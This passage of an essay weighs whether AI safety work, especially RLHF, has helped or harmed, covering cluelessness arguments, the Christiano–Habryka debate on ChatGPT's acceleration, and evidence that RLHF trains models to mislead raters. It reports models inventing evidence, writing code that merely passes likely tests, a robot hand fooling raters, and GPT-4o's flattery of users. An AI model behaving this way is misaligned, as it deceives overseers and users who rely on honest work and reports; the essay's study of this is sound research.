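Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funding training programmes and other efforts to bring people into the field, defended the record in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Her best guess is that the work of groups focused on global catastrophes has been "very positive on net", even counting the damage done by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, told her that getting people to think about transformative AI had probably left the world in a much better position.

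A commenter brought up the movement's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One person replied that the companies had not sped AI up enough to matter much, and that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them.

Bergal has good evidence for the narrower claim that the programmes her team funds change what people do. In a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60 percent listed a programme or organisation that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Whether those people have made AI safer is a matter of judgement, and Bergal is judging work funded by her own team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

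Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for the same funder, feared at a 2015 conference that worries about AI would distract a charitable movement from the world's poor. In April 2026, he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) that the worriers had been right about how important AI would become, and that he now trusted their forecasts much more. But they could have been right about AI and also have made it arrive sooner, a possibility that the blogger henryaj discussed in a reply, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*.

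People inside the field also have doubts. When AI safety experts were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), one of their most common answers about the movement's mistakes was that it had fuelled a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer warned that the sample might not be representative.

Joe Carlsmith's defence has the most caveats. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains his move and tentatively judges that the company does more good than harm. He also thinks that the technology it is building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for preventing that. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

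## The view that the record shows the sign cannot be known

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose strict definition of robustness appeared earlier, thinks that careful people can't judge, even roughly, whether AI safety work has done more good than harm. Critics and defenders of the work both assume that they can. He argued this in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026).

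DiGiovanni's argument concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, including beings who may live millions of years from now. He argues that to prefer one project to another on these grounds, people need reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. He thinks they have no such reason, because they understand the consequences too coarsely. "AI takes over" covers an enormous number of futures, some much better than others, and there are other futures that nobody has imagined. He calls this *unawareness*. He concludes that impartial altruism gives no reason to choose any action over any other, although honesty, compassion and other values still do.

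### Expected value as a range

People normally calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. DiGiovanni objects that any single set of probabilities for the far future would be arbitrary. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), he calculates an expected value with every set that the evidence allows and keeps all the results.

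Suppose a foundation is considering funding a safety project that does 10 units of good if it makes AI companies more careful and 10 units of harm if it makes them complacent. Nobody can say why an 80 percent chance of the good outcome is a better estimate than 20 percent.

| Chance of the good outcome | Value of the project | Value with a certain extra benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 7 |
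| 20% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 | −5 |

The project's expected value is the whole range from −6 to 6. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every set of probabilities. Doing nothing, worth 0, is worse than the project in the top row and better in the bottom row, so the foundation can't rank the two. This differs from a tie because the extra unit of benefit would break a tie, but here it only shifts the range to −5 to 7, which still includes 0.

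DiGiovanni applied the method to AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if an AI tries to get around them. He guessed that working on it could do anything from lowering the chance of a lasting AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1, since it might make companies complacent or draw people away from better research. He said he had made up the numbers, and that this was the point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The example therefore illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. Someone who could defend a reduction of between 0.1 and 2 points would have a clear benefit to weigh against the other effects.

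A common reply is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone posting on behalf of the AI model Claude compared the problem to drawing a coin from an urn in which every biased coin is matched by one equally biased toward the other side. The chance of either side is then exactly one half, even though nobody knows which coin will be drawn. DiGiovanni accepts that answer for the urn, but nobody knows whether undiscovered effects are balanced in the same way. They might not be if, for example, people who want to act think more readily of reasons in favour, or anxious people think more readily of reasons against.

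Other critics ask how coarse an understanding has to be before people must suspend judgement. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that this threshold is unclear, and *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that even a very hard question can sometimes be answered reasonably. DiGiovanni sets the threshold at the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. This test is usable, but people can still disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

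### The pessimistic induction

People are usually right to make everyday decisions without considering every possibility. A cook who leaves out the salt knows roughly what will happen, and has seen similar changes turn out as expected. DiGiovanni argues that people trying to improve the far future lack both advantages. They don't understand the mechanisms well, and many past discoveries have changed whether a project seemed to help or harm. He infers that more such discoveries remain to be made, so today's verdicts are not robust. This is a *pessimistic induction*, the inference that present judgements will probably be overturned because past judgements of the same kind were.

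His examples include early warnings about AI. Another is from 2024, when many people who worried about AI grew more supportive of the US government taking over the most advanced projects to stay ahead of China. If China was unlikely to build the most advanced AI first, the main effect of government control might be to make an AI-assisted coup easier.

DiGiovanni also borrows a thought experiment from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never have thought of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people today may be in a similar position, but they don't draw DiGiovanni's conclusion. They think that even the lowest reasonable estimate for work on AI risk is above 0.001 lives saved per $100. DiGiovanni answers that this estimate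 greatly understates how badly such work could backfire.

A simple model shows how much the induction depends on the details of the record. Suppose that n important considerations remain undiscovered and that each has an independent chance q of flipping the sign. The chance that today's verdict has the right sign in the end is the chance of an even number of flips:

½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ

If q is 20 percent, a verdict that looks certain today has an 80 percent chance of being right with one discovery to come, 61 percent with three and 51 percent with seven. If q is only 2 percent, the chance is still 88 percent with seven to come. DiGiovanni would object to choosing a single value for q or n. Still, in this model a few past reversals aren't enough to make present judgement worthless, because reversals would have to be frequent and many more would have to be still to come.

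The induction also applies to the claims of critics of safety work. If undiscovered considerations could overturn the claim that RLHF was good for the world, they could just as easily overturn the claim that it was bad.

### Whether anyone has found a clear reversal

Ben West, who has been involved in effective altruism for more than a decade, doubted that the record contains the reversals DiGiovanni's argument depends on. He and DiGiovanni debated this between July 3 and July 11, 2026, in the thread that Tremlett and DiGiovanni had started.

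West asked for the clearest example of a flip, in which people had a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero, learned of a new consideration, and ended with a narrow range on the other side. He didn't think early warnings about AI qualified, because he guessed that most people involved had always thought the warnings could easily do harm.

DiGiovanni replied that this standard was stricter than his argument required. He calls a verdict robust if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about unknown considerations. He thought most early advocates had believed their work was robustly positive in that sense, however unsure they were about the size of the benefit. A discovery that moves the middle of a wide range from good to bad is some evidence that the first verdict wasn't robust.

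His best candidate for meeting West's standard came from animal welfare. Many people thought persuading others to eat less beef was clearly good, until they learned that people may replace beef with meat from smaller animals, which would make many more animals suffer. He conceded that clear flips are harder to find in work on the far future, because the people who do it usually admit they are very uncertain. He added that one would expect this if they are clueless. But one would also expect it if they are sensibly cautious, so the lack of clear flips supports neither side.

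West answered that people had known about these risks all along but had misjudged them. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to an idea. At a conference in 2015, someone told West that MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, was doing net harm for this reason. West said he would be surprised if Oliver Habryka had not considered the risk before starting Lightcone. He thought he had first come across the beef problem in a 2007 post. He added that people talked a lot about finding new crucial considerations when he joined the movement, but that today's debates mostly seem like more precise versions of those from 2016.

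DiGiovanni calls many of these cases "coarse awareness". People knew in general terms that something could backfire, but arguably gave the risk too little weight because they didn't know specifically how it could happen. He counts such cases as evidence for the induction.

West has the stronger argument about the history. DiGiovanni himself wrote in *Quotes* that pretty much all the backfire effects he had collected were already known. The AI safety record therefore contains little evidence of dangers that nobody had thought of. But DiGiovanni is right that a vague warning can be nearly useless. Someone who knew in 2011 that attention could be hazardous could not have predicted that Altman would recommend Bostrom's book and, a few months later, propose an AI laboratory to Musk.

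Almost any mistake can be attributed to coarse awareness. A forecaster who gave rain a 20 percent chance on a day when it poured also lacked detailed knowledge of how the rain would form, but that doesn't show that weather forecasting is impossible. DiGiovanni would have to show that people could not have avoided the errors by estimating the known risks more carefully. The exchange didn't settle whether they could have, and West's impression that new considerations have become rare is a reason to think q is small.

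West also asked whether the problem could ever be solved. DiGiovanni suspected that people would still be clueless even with a theory of movements that try to shape new technologies that was about as good as twentieth-century economics. The theory would have to cover an extremely complicated web of causes, and accuracy about the next few years would not carry over to the far future. He believed that nobody could yet know the sign, but that the main obstacle was missing knowledge, which sufficiently advanced AI might overcome.

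Another participant thought the movement was too young to provide a fair test, and proposed gunpowder as an older example. The alchemists who made it were looking for eternal life, and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. West found such cases less compelling than they first appear, partly because research on how long historical effects last tends to find weaker effects than people imagine. But he agreed that failing to find past sign flips doesn't rule out future ones.

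### Karnofsky's odds

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies robustly good. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview released in October 2025, he defended a milder version of the view that the sign cannot be known. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people doing well-defined safety projects could be 60 percent confident of helping, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" and would get closer to even as people learned of more considerations.

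One project they discussed was protecting AI systems against sabotage. If China and the United States each fear that the other has tampered with its AI systems, both might hesitate to race ahead. Better protection would remove that fear, which could make them more willing to race. Karnofsky replied that frightened governments might race anyway. He thought the argument could go either way, and he expected most other projects to have similar problems.

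Much of this uncertainty comes from the long period he is considering. Karnofsky said that if people judged malaria nets by their effect on all future generations, those odds would also be close to even. When Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for effects over the next few decades, Karnofsky agreed that a narrower aim makes such confidence more reasonable. This matters for the five interventions because someone can be clueless about a policy's effects over the next billion years and still have good evidence about whether it makes a disaster more likely in the next ten.

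Karnofsky works on AI anyway because the stakes are so large. If a project has a 51 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its expected value is +20. DiGiovanni would not accept the 51 percent figure. If the evidence is consistent with any probability of good from 45 to 55 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −100 to +100. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the question, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

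He was more confident about the field as a whole, and thought that doubling every kind of safety work would have better than 51 to 49 odds of doing good. If projects are equally large and independent, and each has a 51 percent chance of helping, the chance that their total effect is good is 58 percent for about 100 projects and 98 percent for about 10,000. But errors cancel out only if people make different ones, and some of the same people were behind more than one of the five interventions.

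### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tested what happens to agents who refuse to act without a guaranteed gain. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the software engineer who posted them reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, agents could choose among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or do nothing and score zero. Whenever an agent tried a project, it received a noisy signal of the project's true value. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

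| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starts from a single best guess and updates it | 661 |
| Keeps a range of estimates and picks at random among options it can't rule out | 670 |
| Keeps the same range but acts only if the worst estimate is above zero | 0 |

The difference between the top two scores was statistical noise. The cautious agent never acted. Its ranges began wide enough to include harm and never narrowed, because it never tried anything. The agent that picked at random began with the same ranges but ruled out nearly all the bad options within 100 steps.

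DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. He thinks impartial altruism gives no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else, and that people can use their other values to choose. His rule therefore permits the behaviour of the agent that scored 670. The result counts against the view that cluelessness is a reason to do nothing.

The agents did well because they could see how their choices turned out. In a further simulation, agents had no such feedback and made a single choice between two actions with opposite effects. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. AI safety lies somewhere between the two simulations, because researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model more truthful but not whether it has changed the chance of extinction.

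The essay's last model gives feedback a price. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step, or try an unfamiliar one. If the new field is good, it's worth 2 units per step. If it's bad, the agent pays 50 units once, loses a step and goes home. Over T steps the possible gain is T and the possible loss is 51, so the agent should try the new field if the chance p that it is good satisfies

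p > 51 / (T + 51)

With 100 steps left, exploring is justified only if the chance p is above 34 percent, but with 500 steps 9 percent is enough. So even by DiGiovanni's strict rule, someone who can say only that p lies between 15 and 90 percent should explore if 500 steps remain. DiGiovanni answered that nobody knows how much time is left, and that learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all the ones that determine the sign.

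The model also assumes that the agent survives its mistakes. If a bad field instead kills the agent, exploring yields 2T with probability p and otherwise nothing, while staying home yields T. Exploring is then better only if p is above 50 percent, however long the horizon, and the person with the range from 15 to 90 percent can no longer rank the options. Learning by doing is therefore easier to justify for a training method that researchers can drop after a bad audit than for a step that would be hard to reverse, such as founding an AI company.

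## Did RLHF speed up AI development?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months companies and investors around the world were investing heavily in language models. OpenAI had trained the chatbot with RLHF, which researchers had developed partly as a safety measure. Critics of safety work often use RLHF as their main example of a safety technique that sped up AI development. Whether they are right depends on how much ChatGPT changed the pace of AI development, and how much of its success came from RLHF rather than from the underlying model or the free, simple web page.

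### How RLHF works

A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to get useful answers out of GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as requests for a story or a summary, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts and involves no reinforcement learning.
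2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

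P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce strange answers that it wrongly scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, which grew as the model moved further from the version trained only to imitate people.

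### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The basic idea of RLHF is older than OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they were following the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their contribution was to reduce the human effort it required enough to use it on much harder tasks. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

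Christiano gives the rest of the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. At OpenAI he considered simulating the human judgements with software, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling. He tried the method on language models in mid-2017, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, and his team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021, and others used the method to make InstructGPT, the retrained version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022.

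The researchers presented this work as a first step, and Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF "an important building block" in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They also wanted to show that alignment could be cheap, because companies might skip any method that made their models much worse or more expensive. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

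The same results gave any company that wanted a better product a strong commercial reason to use RLHF. Since RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers. But RLHF did not make the models more capable across the board. Scores on several standard tests fell, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training. The capability externality was mainly that people could get more use out of abilities the models already had.

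OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT. It trained ChatGPT in much the same way, but added conversations and used a newer model, GPT-3.5. Staff expected little from it. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

### The argument between Habryka and Christiano

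In his January 2023 post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits. Oliver Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by this claim so soon after ChatGPT's release. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and defenders of the work had told him it wasn't.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of that, since he thought it was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that someone else would have done the same soon, because GPT-3 had been out for a long time and the only other company with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

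Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a considerably better model than GPT-3 even without RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He also thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

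He also thought Habryka's number was too high. Many other things had influenced investment in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the unexpected success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the original GPT-3. If people credited each of these as generously as Habryka had credited ChatGPT, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

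Habryka responded that total AI investment in 2023 was roughly $200 billion to $500 billion, and he thought $50 billion to $125 billion of it depended on which products took off. ChatGPT then needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that part. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 percent.

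Christiano then realized that his objection was flawed because he had added up the effects of independent factors instead of their variances. Suppose that investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower than it was. The variance is then 100² = 10,000, and each independent factor worth $10 billion contributes 10² = 100, so there is room for a hundred such factors rather than ten. ChatGPT was plausibly among the hundred most important influences on AI investment, so the objection doesn't rule out Habryka's figure.

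Another commenter pointed out that credit can correctly add up to more than 100 percent. If a company would not exist had either of its two founders been missing, each is responsible for all of it. Habryka can therefore be right about ChatGPT without taking credit away from GPT-3 or Google.

By the end they agreed roughly about the money but not about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
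|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% | $10 billion, or 2–5% of his total |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Part played by RLHF | Supervised training would have done nearly as well | At least half of the effect |

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, so he guessed that each dollar did three to five times as much damage. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. By his estimate, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, or 28 to 56 lost days in the break-even calculation.

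In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent". Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which fits his guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His estimate covers only his own contribution, so it can't be compared directly with Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT.

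All of these numbers are guesses. One commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, because four companies spending $50 billion each would need to hire about 55,000 people each. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the large companies combined. If that is right, an extra $10 billion would be a much larger share of AI investment than the 2 to 5 percent Christiano had accepted.

The timing of GPT-4 gives some reason to prefer Christiano's range for the release itself. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Some of the team wanted to delay ChatGPT and launch it with GPT-4, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the public excitement would have started then anyway, a loss of 8 to 16 weeks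 would mean that AI progress had depended almost entirely on that excitement, but researchers and chip makers were already hard at work without it.

But GPT-4 might not have had the same effect. Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while after seeing GPT-4, and without ChatGPT they might have sold the model only to programmers. The timing is also weak evidence about RLHF's effect, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too. Releasing the chatbot a few months later would have been very different from nobody having developed RLHF.

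### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

The clearest numbers come from InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and to those of a model trained with only the supervised step 73 percent of the time. By the preference formula above, these rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 1.0 points. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for roughly 60 percent of the improvement over GPT-3, close to Habryka's "at least half".

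Better prompting could achieve some of that improvement with less work. Adding a few well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced how often raters preferred InstructGPT's output from 85 percent to 71 percent, which roughly halved its advantage in log-odds, from 1.7 to 0.9. A company could add such a prompt without users seeing it, which supports Christiano's claim that cruder techniques can achieve a lot. Paid raters' preferences are also only a rough guide to whether the public will like a product or investors will fund its rivals.

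Christiano relied more on a comparison of two later versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained one, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that raters had scored highly. It trained the other, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

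This comparison has two problems. OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions, including the training data. Text-davinci-002 also relied on human feedback, since people had scored the answers it imitated, and some researchers would call that a simple form of reinforcement learning. The comparison can show what the reward model and the third step added, but not what would have happened if nobody had thought of training on people's ratings.

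Text-davinci-002 had not gone through the full RLHF process, which also weakens another argument for Christiano's side, that the chat page must have mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's success. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in an interview for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year before ChatGPT. Even if those models caused no sensation, text-davinci-002 was one of the main ones, so their reception doesn't show that RLHF was unimportant. Leike himself admitted that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

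Habryka thought he had found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot (Sydney) began behaving badly in public. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if this was right, RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. A commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. For example, Bing's chatbot repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers hadn't used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Bing with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

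Bing is weak evidence because it is unclear whether it was trained with RLHF. OpenAI told Heaven only that Microsoft had customised one of OpenAI's newer models and that the result included "advancements from ChatGPT", which may have included RLHF. Bing could also search the web, and users planted pages there to provoke it, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT did not.

One commenter on the case suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent its worst ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst answers, because even one can end up in the news. If so, comparisons of average quality, such as those Christiano relied on, would understate RLHF's commercial value.

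Schulman's account is the most informative, because he knew how OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman thought that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning. He said a single round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, which he said would have been hard and a bit more like reinforcement learning.

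That puts the truth between the two positions. Simply imitating good conversations, as Christiano proposed, would probably have produced a noticeably worse chatbot. But a determined company had another way to get most of the benefit, so the share Habryka credits to RLHF looks too high. The InstructGPT figures don't change this, because the supervised model in that comparison had only the single round of training that Schulman considered inadequate. Schulman and his colleague Liam Fedus also gave much of the credit to training on conversations. Schulman said contractors find it easier to judge what a helpful assistant should say than how to complete a text helpfully.

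Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something just as good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 made him change direction. Habryka replied to Christiano that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up AI. Ouyang and colleagues list work from 2018 and 2019 that used human feedback to train systems for translation and conversation. The idea was already known, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have been using it on a large commercial model by 2022.

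### What would settle the question

A company could measure RLHF's contribution much better than anyone has so far by giving the same base model to two teams with equal budgets for human labour. One team would use RLHF, and the other would use only repeated rounds of supervised training. The company would then randomly assign members of the public to one of the two chatbots, and count how many people came back and how often each chatbot produced something scandalous. If the two did about equally well, that would support Christiano's view of RLHF, even if Habryka was right about ChatGPT.

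The experiment would not show how ChatGPT changed investment. To learn that, historians would need budgets and internal messages showing Google's and Microsoft's spending plans from before November 2022 and why the companies changed them. Even then, people would have to estimate how much each extra dollar speeds up AI progress, which is where Christiano and Habryka disagreed most.

Later training methods give some support to Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, developers train the language model directly to favour the answers people chose. Another method needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, instead of a comparison between answers. These methods show that the reward model, the complicated part of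 RLHF, was not essential. But they still depend on people's judgements of a model's answers, and they appeared after ChatGPT had given developers a reason to look for them.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through hard problems step by step, have driven much of the progress since 2024. OpenAI's history suggests that they grew mainly out of other reinforcement learning work rather than RLHF. If they had grown mainly out of RLHF, its effect on capabilities would be far larger than anyone estimated in 2023. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Sam Altman credits the early ideas for reasoning models to Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and two colleagues. Pachocki and Sidor had earlier scaled up reinforcement learning on the video game Dota, when most people thought it wouldn't work. RLHF may still have helped, since Schulman described training models to follow instructions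 as OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning project in 2022. However, the company had other reasons to pursue reinforcement learning and other people who were good at it.

On the evidence so far, RLHF probably brought powerful AI forward by a few days to a few weeks. The criticism that it sped up AI reaches grade 1 on the reversal scale. It falls just short of grade 2 because Christiano concedes the speed-up but not that it did harm. He thinks that making the world notice AI a week earlier did no major harm and may even have been good.

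## Does RLHF hide bad behaviour instead of removing it?

Critics also argue that RLHF can make unsafe models look safe. The method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and people can only mark down the mistakes they notice.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Raters spot 20 of the errors and approve the other 80 answers. Training could correct those 20 errors, leaving 10 wrong answers, or make them too hard for raters to spot, leaving all 30. Raters would approve all 100 answers in both cases, so a company that looks only at ratings would trust both models equally. John Wentworth made this kind of objection to RLHF.

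*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that a better version of RLHF could solve from limits that call for something else, and it counts the risk of models misleading their raters among the limits. In one cited example, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where it only appeared to reach the object. In another experiment, evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even though they had no time limit.

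Casper and colleagues were more cautious about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. They thought it unclear how much of it RLHF causes. Models without RLHF are also sycophantic, though RLHF makes this worse in some cases.

### Christiano's reply in 2023

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied to this criticism that researchers can still train models without RLHF if they want to see the original problems. They can also train a model on a weak supervisor's judgements and have a stronger supervisor check the results. He thought RLHF therefore made it much easier to produce realistic examples of models fooling their supervisors, which was the failure people worried about.

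He also doubted that RLHF gives companies a false sense of security they would otherwise lack. A company that runs into a problem RLHF can fix will adopt RLHF at that point, or use a cruder fix. He thought critics were too optimistic that superficial faults would force anyone to look for deep solutions. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract soon after Grok's public misbehaviour, which slightly supports his view.

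His first argument applies more to researchers than to companies. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is fooling people will run the stronger check, but a company with good ratings and a launch date may not.

### An experiment on persuading checkers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of experiment Christiano had described. They trained two small open models to imitate good answers and then applied RLHF. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

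The researchers then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. For the reading task they hired 35 people, who had three minutes per question. For the programs they recruited ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each one and could run the code. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score both the people's judgments and the models' work.

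RLHF made people approve the models' work more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
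| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the second row, people caught 59 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF and 35 afterwards. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people were likely to try. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had spotted deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these errors.

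The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and longer deadlines might have helped the checkers. The programming reward also only stood in for human approval, since a program scored if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The rule agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. Training had fewer side effects when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, so the trouble came mainly from what they rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

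This is good evidence that RLHF can do what the critics fear. It also supports Christiano's reply, because the researchers could measure the effect only by running RLHF and checking the results against a better standard.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it made the model flatter users so much. The updated model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

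*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release an update that made ChatGPT more flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and a trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

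OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it partly by seeing whether users approved. That check can't catch a model that has learned to please people, yet its results were part of why OpenAI ignored its own testers. This false assurance was harmful because it led the company to take less care.

However, the public noticed the flattery almost immediately, and the versions before the update had also been trained with RLHF. The episode shows that a badly chosen reward can make a model worse, not that the model would have been better without RLHF. OpenAI's admission brings the charge to grade 2 on the reversal scale, but not to grade 3, because OpenAI withdrew one update and kept using RLHF.

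### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour at work

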